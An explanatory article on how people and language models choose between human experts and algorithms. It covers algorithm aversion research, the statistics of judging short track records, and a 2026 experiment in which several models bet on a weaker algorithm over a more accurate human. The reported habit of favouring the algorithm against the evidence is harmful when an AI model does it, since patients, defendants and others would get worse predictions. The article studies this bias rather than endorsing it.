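# How language models choose between human experts and algorithms, and what happens when they pick the worse predictor

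## Human experts, algorithms and the model that chooses between them

Many decisions in medicine, finance, hiring and the courts depend on a prediction, which can often come from either a trained human expert or an algorithm. "Algorithm" here means any computational predictor, from a score that a nurse could add up on paper to a language model. Organisations now also use language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to help make these decisions. The model may then have to choose whether to rely on the expert or the algorithm.

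Suppose a hospital uses an assistant built on a language model. The assistant has a cardiologist's last ten predictions of whether a patient had heart disease, the last ten predictions from a risk score (a formula that turns factors such as age and blood pressure into a probability), and the true diagnosis in each case. The cardiologist was right nine times and the score five times. A new patient arrives, and the assistant must say which prediction the hospital should use. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) gave language models nearly the same choice, framed as a $100 bet.

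A track record is a list of past predictions with their true outcomes. On this one, the cardiologist looks like the stronger predictor, meaning the more accurate of the two sources on this task. But psychologists have compared human and statistical forecasts since the 1950s, and algorithms usually do better. A meta-analysis from 2000, which pooled 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour, put their advantage at about 10% on average. Someone who knew nothing about this cardiologist or this score might therefore reasonably favour the score at first. The difficulty is giving up that preference when the track record favours the cardiologist.

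### Three roles for the model

The hospital assistant in this case chooses between two outside sources, a human expert and an algorithm, and makes no diagnosis itself. Both sources have already made predictions, and delegation here means assigning the next prediction to one of them. The assistant can fail by choosing the weaker source. Choosing the algorithm when the available evidence favours the human is called over-delegation.

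Suppose instead that the hospital lets the model read the patient's file and estimate the risk itself, with the option of passing the case to the cardiologist, which is called escalation. The model is now one of the two predictors. To escalate well, it has to estimate how likely it is to be wrong about this particular patient, perhaps without any track record of its own, and weigh that against the use of a doctor's time. Skill at comparing two sets of predictions made by others doesn't help much with this.

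The cardiologist may instead keep the decision and ask the model for advice. The outcome then depends on how the cardiologist uses the advice as well as on its quality, because the cardiologist may ignore good advice or accept bad advice. Overreliance means accepting advice that is wrong, or worse than one's own judgement. The hoped-for result is complementarity, where the person and the algorithm together do better than either does alone.

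These roles are easy to confuse because a single product can fill all of them. A model that reads track records perfectly when choosing between predictors might still escalate the wrong cases, and a hospital that measured only the model's choices would not find out what its doctors do with them. The older experiments on people, which researchers later adapted for language models, also tested different roles, which is partly why their results seem to disagree.

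### Betting on an algorithm after seeing it err

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, had 361 people act as business school admissions officers. Participants saw application data on real past students, such as test scores and interview quality, and forecast how well each student had later performed relative to classmates. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same data. In a practice stage of 15 students, one group saw how its own forecasts turned out, another saw how the model's turned out, another saw both, and a control group skipped the stage. Participants then chose whether to be paid based on their own forecasts or the model's for ten new students, with one choice covering all ten. They would earn a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual result.

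Everyone would have done better on average by betting on the model, which would have earned them $1.78, against $1.38 from their own forecasts. Yet people who had seen the model make forecasts chose it less often than people who had not. Dietvorst and colleagues ran five studies of this kind, in which 741 people saw both track records before betting. Of these, 610 (83%) saw the model perform better, but the 741 as a group were still among the least likely to bet on it. Among only those who saw the model perform better, the reluctance persists in three of the four studies that allow the comparison. In the fourth, the gap is small enough to be due to chance.

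This is algorithm aversion, which means trusting or using an algorithm less than its accuracy warrants. Dietvorst and colleagues illustrate their explanation with a driver who leaves the usual route on a hunch, arrives twenty minutes late and shrugs it off, but who might stop trusting a GPS that had suggested the same detour. The confidence ratings in the first study fit this account. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model was 3.04 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen the model's forecasts. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves.

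Disappointed expectations probably play some part, but they cannot be the whole explanation. In a later study, which involved ranking American states by airline passengers, the control group expected the model to get about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and it got 6. They expected a human to get about 17 right, and the human got 2. They had therefore overrated the human by a larger factor, yet seeing the human's errors did not discourage participants from betting on the human. Participants also rated people as better than the model at learning from mistakes. *No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI* (Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for the idea that this belief matters. In its experiments, with 905 participants, the preference for humans over AI shrank when both showed improvement over time.

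Aversion in this sense makes people less likely to choose an algorithm, but it doesn't make them refuse it altogether. In the largest airline study, among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast, 63% bet on it if they had not seen it perform, and 55% did if they had.

In most of these studies the participant was also one of the two predictors, which makes them hard to compare with the hospital assistant. In the last study, participants only chose. Dietvorst and colleagues matched each of 354 new participants with a stranger from the first study, showed them what that stranger had seen, and had them bet on either the stranger or the model. As before, seeing the model perform made people less likely to pick it. But they were more willing to bet on the model over a stranger than the original participants had been to bet on it over themselves.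 Comparisons across experiments need caution, but vanity seems to explain some of the aversion and leave much of it unexplained.

### The opposite tendency

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, approached the question through advice. Their participants made an estimate, received a piece of advice, and then gave a final estimate. The measure is the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

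A weight on advice of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it outright. In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, then all received the same advice, 163 pounds (he weighed 164). Half read that the number came from other people and half that it came from an algorithm. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged earlier participants' guesses. The average weight on advice was 0.30 under the human label and 0.45 under the algorithmic one. At those averages, someone who first guessed 143 pounds would raise their guess by 6 pounds under the human label and by 9 under the algorithmic one.

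The tendency held for forecasts of song rankings and even for guesses about whom a stranger would find attractive. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers, recruited mostly through a professional society for the study of judgement, to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average they predicted the opposite result.

Logg and colleagues use the term "algorithm appreciation" for favouring an algorithm over a human source. Unlike algorithm aversion, it is an error only when the human is at least as accurate. A person can show both at once, by favouring an algorithm over a human but still giving the algorithm far too little weight. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told participants that advice came either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm that drew on the estimates of 314 people. To be as accurate as possible, participants should have given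 the person's advice a weight of 0.5 and the algorithm's a weight of 1, but they gave them 0.24 and 0.34.

Logg and colleagues reran the airline task without showing anyone a track record before they chose. When the alternative was another participant, 88% preferred to stake their bonus on the algorithm, and 66% did when the alternative was themselves. The control groups of Dietvorst and colleagues, who had also seen no track record, either leaned towards the model or showed no preference. The two papers therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. People often favour an algorithm they have never seen at work, but quickly lose faith in it once they see it make mistakes.

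Professionals are a partial exception. Logg and colleagues gave the same kind of advice to 70 US national security professionals, who discounted it heavily whatever its source. With algorithmic advice, they were less accurate than lay participants. *Advice taking in medical decision making* (Kostopoulou, 2026) reviews a similar pattern among clinicians, who often prefer their own judgement to a statistical algorithm, and draws on the general tendency to weight one's own opinion above anyone else's advice. A cardiologist who ignores a risk score may therefore be averse to algorithms in particular or to advice in general. Finding out which would require a comparison with how the cardiologist treats advice from another doctor.

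### What decides the direction

*Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Castelo, Lehmann and Bos, 2019) covered a wider range of tasks than either of these experiments. In its first study, people rated their trust in either a qualified human or an algorithm for 26 tasks, from fairly objective ones, such as predicting heart disease, to matters of taste, such as recommending music. The trust gap is the human's rating minus the algorithm's, and a positive gap counts as aversion. Bo and colleagues report that people were averse in 77% of the tasks, which works out to 20 of the 26.

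Castelo and colleagues found that people trusted algorithms less with tasks that seemed more subjective. In *Let the Machine Decide* (2019), a short account of the work, they explain that consumers often assume algorithms are less effective at tasks that humans approach with intuition or emotion. When the researchers made a task seem more objective, people trusted algorithms more with it and used them more.

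In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) pooled 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They argued that whether people prefer an AI or a human depends on two perceptions: whether they think the AI is more capable than a human at the task, and whether they think the task calls for attention to the individual. When people thought the AI was more capable and individual attention was unnecessary, they favoured the AI, with an average effect of d = 0.27. (The statistic d is the difference between two averages in standard deviations; 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium.) Otherwise they favoured the human, by a wider margin (d = −0.50).

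MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives two examples from the analysis. People tend to prefer an AI for forecasting a product's sales, but they are reluctant to use one for diagnosing skin cancer because a diagnosis feels personal, even though AI has proved at least as good as people at it. The heart patient would presumably be reluctant too. The first condition concerns perceived capability, which can differ greatly from AI's actual track record. Coders working for the researchers rated how capable AI would seem in each context.

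A slightly later meta-analysis from consumer research, *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), pooled 440 effects from 76,142 participants over two decades and found a mild average aversion, d = −0.21, that depended strongly on context. The researchers also suspect that research methods produce some of this aversion, and their online repository describes smaller effects in studies with more realistic conditions. These findings are a reason to distrust any single figure for how people feel about algorithms, as are null results from individual studies. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025), people who marked answers to economics questions as correct or incorrect did not systematically favour answers labelled as the work of human economists over those labelled as a chatbot's.

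### Saying and choosing

Some of these studies asked people whom they trust, and others had them act on that trust. Economists call the first a stated preference and the second a revealed preference, and the two often differ. For example, house buyers may say they want a large plot of land and then buy a house on a small one. They may have answered honestly, since they didn't have to consider the price of a large plot until they bought.

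The ratings in Castelo and colleagues' 26 tasks are stated preferences. The bets in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies are revealed preferences, and so is the weight on advice, which measures how far a person's answer moved toward the advice. People seem to favour AI more in their stated preferences than in their revealed ones. Qin and colleagues found that appreciation of AI was stronger in studies of attitudes than in studies of behaviour. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes another meta-analysis, in which people who only evaluated advice showed no significant preference between human and AI sources, but people who had to decide whether to follow it preferred the human.

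A hospital can ask its assistant how much it trusts cardiologists and risk scores, or show it both track records and make it choose between them. Bo and colleagues tested language models both ways, taking the trust ratings from Castelo and colleagues and the bet from Dietvorst and colleagues. A hospital that only asked its assistant about trust would be assuming that the answers predict the assistant's choices.

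Choosing a human over an algorithm doesn't necessarily reveal a preference for humans. Someone who bets on the cardiologist after seeing nine correct predictions against five may only be following the record. A preference shows up only when choices depart from what the evidence warranted, which is why Logg and colleagues kept the advice identical and changed only the label. Antoniou's formal model separates two possible sources of such a preference. A person may believe that algorithms are less able on average, or may dislike relying on one regardless of ability. Better information about performance should weaken the belief but not the dislike. There are signs of something like the dislike in Dietvorst and colleagues' data, where most participants who were equally confident in the model and the human still bet on the human, particularly if they had seen the model perform. Dietvorst and colleagues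 allow that their confidence question may have missed part of what people felt, so the evidence for a pure distaste is suggestive at best.

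## How to tell which predictor deserves the decision

The cardiologist made nine correct predictions and the risk score made five, but with only ten cases, luck could have raised the cardiologist's count or lowered the score's. A simple probability calculation can show how much the assistant should trust the difference.

### What ten cases are worth

Suppose the assistant starts out knowing nothing about either source, so that before the first case it treats every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior, a prior being whatever one believes before seeing the data. After s correct predictions in n cases, a source's expected accuracy on the next case is then

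(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

This is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each record. The cardiologist's expected accuracy is then 10/12, or about 83%, and the score's is 6/12, or 50%. The cardiologist's figure is below 90% because luck probably contributed to nine correct out of ten in such a short record.

The same assumption also gives a probability distribution for each source's true accuracy. The cardiologist's distribution, Beta(10, 2), peaks at 90%, and the score's, Beta(6, 6), is wider and centred on 50%. An accuracy drawn at random from the cardiologist's distribution is higher than one drawn from the score's about 97% of the time, so there is about a 3% chance that the score is the better predictor.

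Bo and colleagues didn't state the odds of their $100 bet. At even odds, a correct prediction wins $100 and a wrong one loses $100, so the expected gain from betting on the cardiologist is

$100 × 10/12 − $100 × 2/12 ≈ $67

and the expected gain from betting on the score is zero. Different odds would change these amounts, but the cardiologist remains the better bet as long as both sources pay the same.

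The 97% figure treats the two records as independent, which is a simplification because both sources made predictions about the same ten patients. Only the patients on whom they disagreed provide evidence about which source is better. The diagnosis is either yes or no, so exactly one source was right in each disagreement. If the score was also wrong about the one patient the cardiologist misdiagnosed, the cardiologist was right in all four disagreements. If the score was right about that patient, the cardiologist was right in five out of six. With a uniform prior on the share of disagreements in which the cardiologist is right, the chance that the cardiologist is the better predictor is 97% in the first case and 94% in the second, so the simplification makes little difference here.

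### How strong a belief in algorithms would have to be

The best excuse for betting on the score anyway is that algorithms usually beat people. A uniform prior leaves that knowledge out, so suppose instead that the assistant expects the score to be 90% accurate. How much this should count depends on how firmly the assistant believes it, which one can measure in imaginary earlier cases. A prior with a weight of w cases is equivalent to having already watched the score get 0.9w predictions right out of w. Adding the five correct predictions out of ten gives an expected accuracy of

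(0.9w + 5) ÷ (w + 10)

For the score to be the better bet, this has to exceed the cardiologist's 10/12. Multiplying both sides by 12(w + 10) gives

10.8w + 60 > 10w + 100
0.8w > 40
w > 50

The prior must therefore be equivalent to more than 50 earlier cases, over five times as many as the actual record contains. Even that assumes a generous starting expectation of 90%. If the assistant expected 85%, the prior would have to be equivalent to more than 200 cases, and if it expected 83% or less, no number would be enough.

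A belief that algorithms usually win is a belief about their advantage over people, though, and needn't imply any particular accuracy. If the assistant gives both sources a prior worth w cases and expects the algorithm to be ten percentage points more accurate, the algorithm starts 0.1w correct predictions ahead. The cardiologist was right nine times and the score five, so w has to exceed 40 for the assistant to favor the score. If the cardiologist had been right seven times and the score six, any w above 10 would be enough. A moderate belief in algorithms can reasonably settle a contest that close, but shouldn't outweigh the cardiologist's actual four-case lead.

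A hospital could hold a belief this firm if it had already checked the score on thousands of similar patients. But a score that is truly 90% accurate gets five or fewer right out of ten only about once in 600 such runs, so the hospital should suspect that its patients or data had changed. Studies of other algorithms are a weaker basis for the belief. However many there are, they mostly establish how well algorithms do on average, not how far this one departs from that average. The heart disease prompt in the betting experiment gave neither kind of evidence, only the information that someone had built an algorithm.

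### What the comparison studies support

Still, a long research record supports the belief. The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the early evidence in his 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. It compared clinical prediction, in which a person weighs the facts in their head, with statistical (or mechanical) prediction, in which a formula or table does it. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that about 20 comparisons existed by 1954, and that the statistical method did at least as well in every one. Meehl had originally counted one of them as a win for the clinicians, but its statistics turned out to be inflated and it should have been a tie.

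In an early study published in 1943, Sarbin compared counsellors with an equation at predicting college freshmen's grades. The equation used only an aptitude test score and the student's high school record. The counsellors had both of these, plus a personality inventory, a vocational interest test, an eight-page background form and an interview. They did about as well as the equation for female students and significantly worse for male students.

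The 10% average advantage comes from *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis of 136 studies. Mechanical prediction substantially outperformed clinical prediction in 33% to 47% of them, depending on the analysis. Grove and Meehl also tallied these studies, which contained 617 comparisons, and counted a win only if the gap was at least as large as that between hit rates of 50% and 60%. By this standard, the formula won 64 studies, the clinicians won 8, and the other 64 were roughly ties, so the formula rarely lost but won less than half the time.

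Grove and Meehl had hoped to find areas where clinicians do better, but the clinicians' eight wins had no profession or subject in common. They attribute the wins to a combination of chance and clinicians having more information than the formula in most studies. Experience and training also made little difference to how clinicians fared against the formula, so a track record is a better guide than the word "expert". Grove and Meehl excluded studies in which the two methods made predictions about different people, since one method might have had the easier cases. They dropped some other comparisons because clinicians could decline to predict and the formula couldn't, which creates the same problem. A hospital comparing track records should be just as careful, because a cardiologist who skips the difficult patients can look better than one who doesn't.

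Evidence closer to the heart patient's case is less favourable to algorithms. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) covers 31 studies of statistical rules for diagnosing 13 conditions, including blood clots, fractures and pneumonia. These studies made 46 comparisons between a rule and clinicians' judgement. In 36 of them, the rule and the clinicians missed a similar proportion of diagnoses, though in 9 of those 36 the rule also spared more patients from further testing. The rule missed more diagnoses in 8 comparisons and fewer in 2, but in those 2 it raised more false alarms. Sanders and colleagues suspect that one common flaw in the studies, a failure to keep researchers unaware of the true diagnosis, biased the results towards the rules.

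Near-ties are common in both reviews, so the two don't really contradict each other. But someone choosing between a cardiologist and a risk score has less reason to give the score a head start than someone choosing between a counsellor and a grade formula. Neither review comes close to justifying a head start worth 40 or 50 cases for an algorithm that has just got half its predictions wrong.

### Why a person might predict better

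The most obvious advantage a person can have is information that never reaches the algorithm. A cardiologist can talk to the patient and examine them, while the score works only from whatever someone entered in the record. In *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023), Alur, Laine and colleagues describe this with a simple model. Let the outcome be

Y = X + U + noise

where X is recorded data and U is something that only the expert can see. A good algorithm can make precise use of X. The expert sees both but uses them crudely, noting only whether each points up or down, and is somewhat inconsistent. The algorithm can easily be more accurate overall, and yet the expert's prediction contains information about U that no algorithm could extract from X.

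To find out whether real experts have such information, Alur and colleagues pair patients whose recorded data are almost identical, then repeatedly swap the doctors' decisions at random within the pairs. If the doctors were using only the recorded data, the swapped decisions should fit the outcomes about as well as the real ones. They applied the test to emergency patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding, comparing doctors' decisions to admit or discharge with a standard nine-input risk score. The real decisions fitted better than the swapped ones, which is strong evidence that the doctors were using information the score lacked, even though the score was arguably more accurate than the doctors.

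Extra information doesn't by itself make someone the better predictor, as Sarbin's counsellors showed. It helps most when a single fact overrides everything else. In Meehl's example, a man's habits make it very likely that he will go to the cinema this week, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should predict that he won't. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, so a person who notices one is right to overrule the formula.

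People may see exceptions where there are none. Suppose a doctor overrules a formula ten times, and only two of those cases are real exceptions. The doctor gains two correct predictions. But if the formula would have been right about 90% of the other eight patients, the doctor loses a net of about six correct predictions on them. Overruling a yes-or-no prediction improves accuracy only when the new fact makes the formula more likely to be wrong than right.

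Conditions can also change after the algorithm is built. The hospital might start receiving sicker patients from another clinic, or switch to a laboratory test that gives higher readings. The cardiologist may notice and adjust, but the score will keep applying the old relationships until someone updates it. Older evidence, including any check of the score on thousands of earlier patients, then loses much of its value, and recent cases should count for more, even if there are only ten.

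Finally, the algorithm may be predicting the wrong thing. A score that estimates the risk of a heart attack over the next ten years doesn't directly show whether a patient has heart disease today. Such a mismatch can also distort the track record. In the bleeding study, the outcome was whether, in retrospect, the patient should have been hospitalised, but doctors consider many other factors when they admit people. A doctor might keep a low-risk patient overnight because nobody at home could call an ambulance, and that would count as an error in a record that tracks only the bleeding. Judges and child protection caseworkers can also face a mismatch between what a score predicts and what they have to decide.

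### From the average to the single case

All of these advantages apply to some cases more than others. The stronger predictor on average may therefore be the weaker one for a particular patient. Imagine 100 patients, 20 of whom have a condition that affects the diagnosis but isn't among the score's inputs:

| Patients | Score correct | Cardiologist correct |
|---|---|---|
| 80 routine patients | 72 | 64 |
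| 20 with the unrecorded condition | 11 | 16 |
| All 100 | 83 | 80 |

A hospital that had to use one source for every patient should pick the score, which would give 83 correct predictions. If it could recognise the 20 unusual patients in advance and use the cardiologist only for them, it would get 88 correct predictions (72 from the score and 16 from the cardiologist).

The general rule is to choose the human when

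P(human correct | case) > P(algorithm correct | case)

and the algorithm when the inequality runs the other way. The vertical bar means "given", and "case" covers everything known about the patient when the choice is made, including the two predictions if they are available. If nothing is known about the patient, both probabilities fall back to the average accuracies. That was the situation in the betting experiment, where the models received no information about the final case, so they had no grounds for treating it as an exception to the record.

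Using the rule requires some way of finding the exceptions before the outcome is known. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, propose one. They sort cases into groups whose members "look the same" to algorithms of a chosen type, meaning that within a group no such algorithm's predictions have more than a negligible relationship with the outcome. The formal condition for a group S is

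|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α

for every algorithm f of that type, where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities move together, and α is a small number. If a doctor's predictions still track the outcome within such a group, the doctor is contributing something that those algorithms can't. A simple formula fitted to the doctor's predictions within the group then has a lower average squared error than any of the algorithms. The improvement is at least four times the square of the covariance between the doctor's predictions and the outcome, minus an allowance of 2α.

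For example, suppose half the patients in a group are ill, and the doctor correctly diagnoses 70% of the ill patients and 70% of the healthy ones. The covariance is 0.1, so the guaranteed improvement is 0.04 if α is negligible. Without the doctor, the best prediction is a 50% chance of illness for everyone, which gives a squared error of 0.25. If the doctor's predictions were unrelated to the outcome, the fitted formula would give them no weight.

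Alur and colleagues tried this on chest X-rays, to detect a partly or fully collapsed lung. The algorithms were at least as good as the doctors on average, but human judgement improved on the algorithmic predictions for nearly 30% of patients, whom the method could identify in advance. The method takes the doctor's opinion as an input to a formula, which isn't quite the same as letting the doctor decide. It also needs a large set of past cases with both predictions and outcomes. Ten cases are too few to divide into groups, so an assistant with so short a record usually has to rely on the averages unless it knows of something like a broken leg.

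### When one kind of error costs more

So far every mistake has counted equally, but missing a case of heart disease is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary test. Suppose the cardiologist and the score disagree about a patient, and let p be the probability that the patient is ill, given everything known, including the disagreement. Acting on the prediction of illness risks a false alarm, with an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, where F is the cost of a false alarm. Acting on the other prediction risks a miss, with an expected cost of p × M, where M is the cost of a miss. The hospital should therefore act on the prediction of illness, whichever source made it, when

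p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the hospital should act on a prediction of illness whenever the chance of illness is above 10%. For a patient with a 20% chance of being ill, it should follow whichever source predicted illness, even though the other source has an 80% chance of being right. A similar calculation that also accounts for the doctor's time determines when a model should escalate.

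Weighing errors by how bad they are can even change which predictor looks better on the original track record. Suppose five of the ten patients were ill and the score predicted illness for all ten, giving it five correct predictions and five false alarms. If the cardiologist's only error was a miss, the score has the better record whenever a miss is more than five times as bad as a false alarm. The hospital could get the same result without the score by testing everyone.

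Something similar happened in one of the studies that Sanders and colleagues reviewed. It covered 8,138 emergency patients who might have had a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, and about 7% had one. Clinicians identified 71% of the patients with clots and correctly cleared 69% of those without. A checklist called the PERC rule, which clears a patient only if none of its warning signs is present, identified 96% but correctly cleared only 25%. The clinicians were therefore right about 69% of all patients, and the checklist was right about 30%. Yet the checklist would have missed about 140 fewer clots, while raising roughly 3,300 more false alarms. It is the better choice if missing a clot is worse than about 24 false alarms.

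The clinicians could have narrowed the gap by being more cautious. A patient counted as cleared when the clinician put the chance of a clot below 15%, and a lower cut-off would have caught more clots but raised more false alarms. Sanders and colleagues think different cut-offs probably account for most of the differences they found between rules and clinicians.

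## The betting experiment: models choose the algorithm even when the human is more accurate

If the cardiologist has made nine correct predictions and the algorithm five, an assistant has good reason to use the cardiologist. Bo and colleagues tested whether language models would follow such records or favour one source because of its label. They collected their main results in mid-2024, released the paper in February 2026, and published it that July in the proceedings of a conference on safe and ethical AI. By then OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had released newer models, so the 2024 figures describe an earlier generation. Newer models did much better when the researchers repeated the experiment in January 2026.

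### What the models saw

Each trial consists of a single message. The heart disease version begins with a statement that "we" have built an algorithm and have asked a cardiologist to make predictions about patients at a local hospital. It then lists ten past patients, each with the algorithm's prediction, the cardiologist's prediction and the actual outcome, where 1 means disease and 0 means none. The model has $100 to bet on whichever source it expects to get a final prediction right. It loses the $100 if it doesn't bet, and it gets no further information. It has to answer "Cardiologist" or "Algorithm" in a fixed format, with no explanation.

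In half the trials the algorithm was 90% accurate and the human 50%, and in the other half the accuracies were reversed. A model that followed the track record would bet on the algorithm in about half the trials, so Bo and colleagues could detect a mistake in either direction. Dietvorst and colleagues could detect only a reluctance to use the algorithm, because their algorithm was the better predictor. Bo and colleagues also randomised which source came first, so that a habit of picking the first option wouldn't look like a preference for algorithms.

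The paper's example prompt doesn't quite match the stated accuracies. The algorithm is right about nine of the ten patients, as stated, but the cardiologist is right about six rather than five. They disagree about five patients, and the algorithm is right about four of those. With the uniform prior used earlier, the algorithm has about an 89% chance of being the better predictor, so it is still clearly the better bet. Six of the ten patients turned out to be ill, so predicting disease for everyone would have matched the cardiologist's accuracy.

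Bo and colleagues don't explain how they produced each record. If they drew every prediction at random, with a 90% or 50% chance of being right, the number of correct predictions would vary, and in about 3% of prompts the supposedly stronger source would have a record no better than the other's. That is too rare to matter for the 2024 results, but it could matter for the rerun, in which the models made few mistakes.

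Heart disease was one of six tasks, each with its own human expert:

| Prediction | Human expert |
|---|---|
| Airport traffic | Air traffic controller |
| Heart disease | Cardiologist |
| Student performance | Admissions officer |
| Recidivism (whether an offender will reoffend) | Probation officer |
| Romantic partners | Matchmaker |
| Film ratings | Film critic |

The eight models came in four pairs, each with a smaller and a larger model: GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo from OpenAI, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet from Anthropic, and the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of both Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 from Meta. (Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and how many it has is a rough measure of its size.) Every model faced every task 100 times with the algorithm stronger and 100 times with the human stronger, for 9,600 trials in total. Bo and colleagues kept the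 models' randomness setting low, so a hundred runs of one model are closer to asking one person the same kind of question a hundred times than to asking a hundred people.

### How often they chose the algorithm

The models favoured the algorithm in all six tasks. They bet on it in 69.9% of the student performance trials and 69.6% of the recidivism trials. If they had always bet on the predictor with the better record, they would have chosen the algorithm about 50% of the time.

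In the student task, the models bet on the algorithm in 69.9% of trials, although it was the stronger predictor in only half. Even if they bet on it every time it was stronger, the other 19.9 percentage points would have to come from trials in which the admissions officer was stronger. The models therefore chose the weaker predictor in at least about 40% of those trials, and in more if they sometimes bet against a stronger algorithm.

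The preference for the algorithm was weakest for heart disease, where 52.8% of answers favored the algorithm, 34.6% favored the cardiologist, and 12.6% were neutral. Excluding neutral answers, the algorithm's share was about 60%.

To compare individual models, Bo and colleagues use relative risk, a ratio common in medical statistics. Here it is

relative risk = P(correct bet | algorithm stronger) ÷ P(correct bet | human stronger)

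A relative risk of 1 means that the model picks the stronger predictor equally often whether it is the human or the algorithm. In the student task, the relative risk for Llama 3 8B, the smaller of the two Llama 3 models, was 18.09. Even if it was always right when the algorithm was stronger, it was right only about 5.5% of the time (100 ÷ 18.09) when the admissions officer was. In the recidivism task, it never chose the probation officer. Claude 3 Haiku's relative risk in that task was 66.34, so it chose the probation officer in at most about 1.5% of the trials where the officer was stronger.

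Most ratios were far less extreme. The median for the two Claude models was 1.74, and the lowest was 1.28, for Claude 3 Sonnet on romantic partners. A model could get a ratio of 1.28 by choosing correctly every time the algorithm was stronger and 78% of the time when the human matchmaker was. Such a model is biased towards algorithms but still chooses the human in most cases where the human is more accurate.

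A relative risk near 1 can result from either good choices or random ones. GPT-4 Turbo showed no consistent lean because, when it picked a source, it usually picked the stronger one. Llama 3.1 8B showed none because its choices were close to random.

Testing eight models on six tasks gave 48 ratios. In 35 of them the model was significantly better at recognising a strong algorithm, and in 3 it was significantly better at recognising a strong human. In the other 10 the difference was small enough to be chance. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about two significant results in 48 tests, which might explain some of the 3 results favouring humans but can't explain the 35 favouring algorithms.

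The bias was concentrated in five of the eight models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, both Llama 3 models and both Claude 3 models significantly favoured the algorithm in all six tasks, which accounts for 30 of the 35 ratios. The other three models (GPT-4 Turbo and the two Llama 3.1 models) produced the remaining five, along with all the reversals and inconclusive results. Bo and colleagues take the 35 ratios to suggest that most of the models would delegate to an algorithm even when it performs worse than the human. That goes a little too far, because the ratio doesn't measure how often a model bets on the weaker source, and a model with a ratio above 1 can still be right most of the time.

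### From the regression to the chance of a correct bet

Bo and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression, a standard way to estimate how several factors affect the chance of a yes-or-no result, which here is whether the model bet on the stronger source. Its estimates give

x = −0.78 + 2.04A + 1.52L + 0.58AL

where A is 1 if the algorithm is the stronger predictor and 0 if the human is, and L is 1 for the larger model in each pair and 0 for the smaller one. The last term applies only when both are 1. The result x is the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct bet, which converts to a probability by

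p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x)

For a smaller model with a stronger human, both A and L are 0, so x is −0.78 and p is about 31%. If the algorithm is stronger instead, x rises to 1.26 and p to 78%. For the larger models, p is 68% with a stronger human and 97% with a stronger algorithm. These probabilities are for an average task, because the calculation sets the regression's task-specific differences to zero.

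When the human was stronger, the smaller models did worse than chance. They bet on the algorithm 78% of the time when it was better and 69% of the time when it was worse, so a large reversal in the evidence shifted their choices by only nine percentage points. An inability to read the record would not by itself explain this, since it would produce about 50% in both conditions. The larger models bet on the algorithm 97% of the time when it was better and 32% of the time when it was worse, so they mostly followed the record but still favored the algorithm.

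Suppose a hospital has a cardiologist who is right 90% of the time and an algorithmic score that is right 50% of the time. Always using the cardiologist would give 90% accuracy, and choosing between the two by coin toss would give 70%. Letting one of the smaller models choose would give about 63%, which is worse than the coin. One of the larger models would give about 77%, which is better than the coin but still about 13 points below always using the cardiologist.

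A second regression, fitted only to the trials in which the human was more accurate, puts the chance of wrongly betting on the algorithm at 68% for smaller models and 26% for larger ones. The first regression implies 69% and 32%. The treatment of neutral answers might explain the difference, because Bo and colleagues report excluding them but still give the size of the second analysis as 4,800 trials, the full number. In both regressions, larger models made this mistake much less often than smaller ones.

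Every term in the main regression has a p-value below 0.001, but these values probably make the results look more general than they are. The analysis accounts for differences between tasks but not between models in the same size group, even though Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3 Haiku, both in the smaller group, behaved very differently. With only four models in each group, the results are strong evidence that these eight models leaned towards algorithms on average, but much weaker evidence about other models of the time.

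### A control with two algorithms

Models might prefer the algorithm because of something in the prompt unrelated to whether the predictor is human, such as a particular word or the order of the options. To check, Bo and colleagues reran two tasks with two algorithms instead of an algorithm and a human. They called them "Algorithm A" and "Algorithm B" in the recidivism task, and gave them meaningless names, "Algorithm g31XK" and "Algorithm ELeyT", in the student task. As before, one was right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and they tested each algorithm as the more accurate one.

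The preference disappeared, with Algorithm A receiving 50% of the bets across all eight models. In the student task, ELeyT received 52% after the researchers excluded GPT-3.5 Turbo, which preferred ELeyT. They attributed that model's preference to chance, but a stable bias toward the name seems just as plausible, because a model at a low randomness setting can favour an arbitrary string quite consistently. None of the other models showed a significant preference between the two meaningless names.

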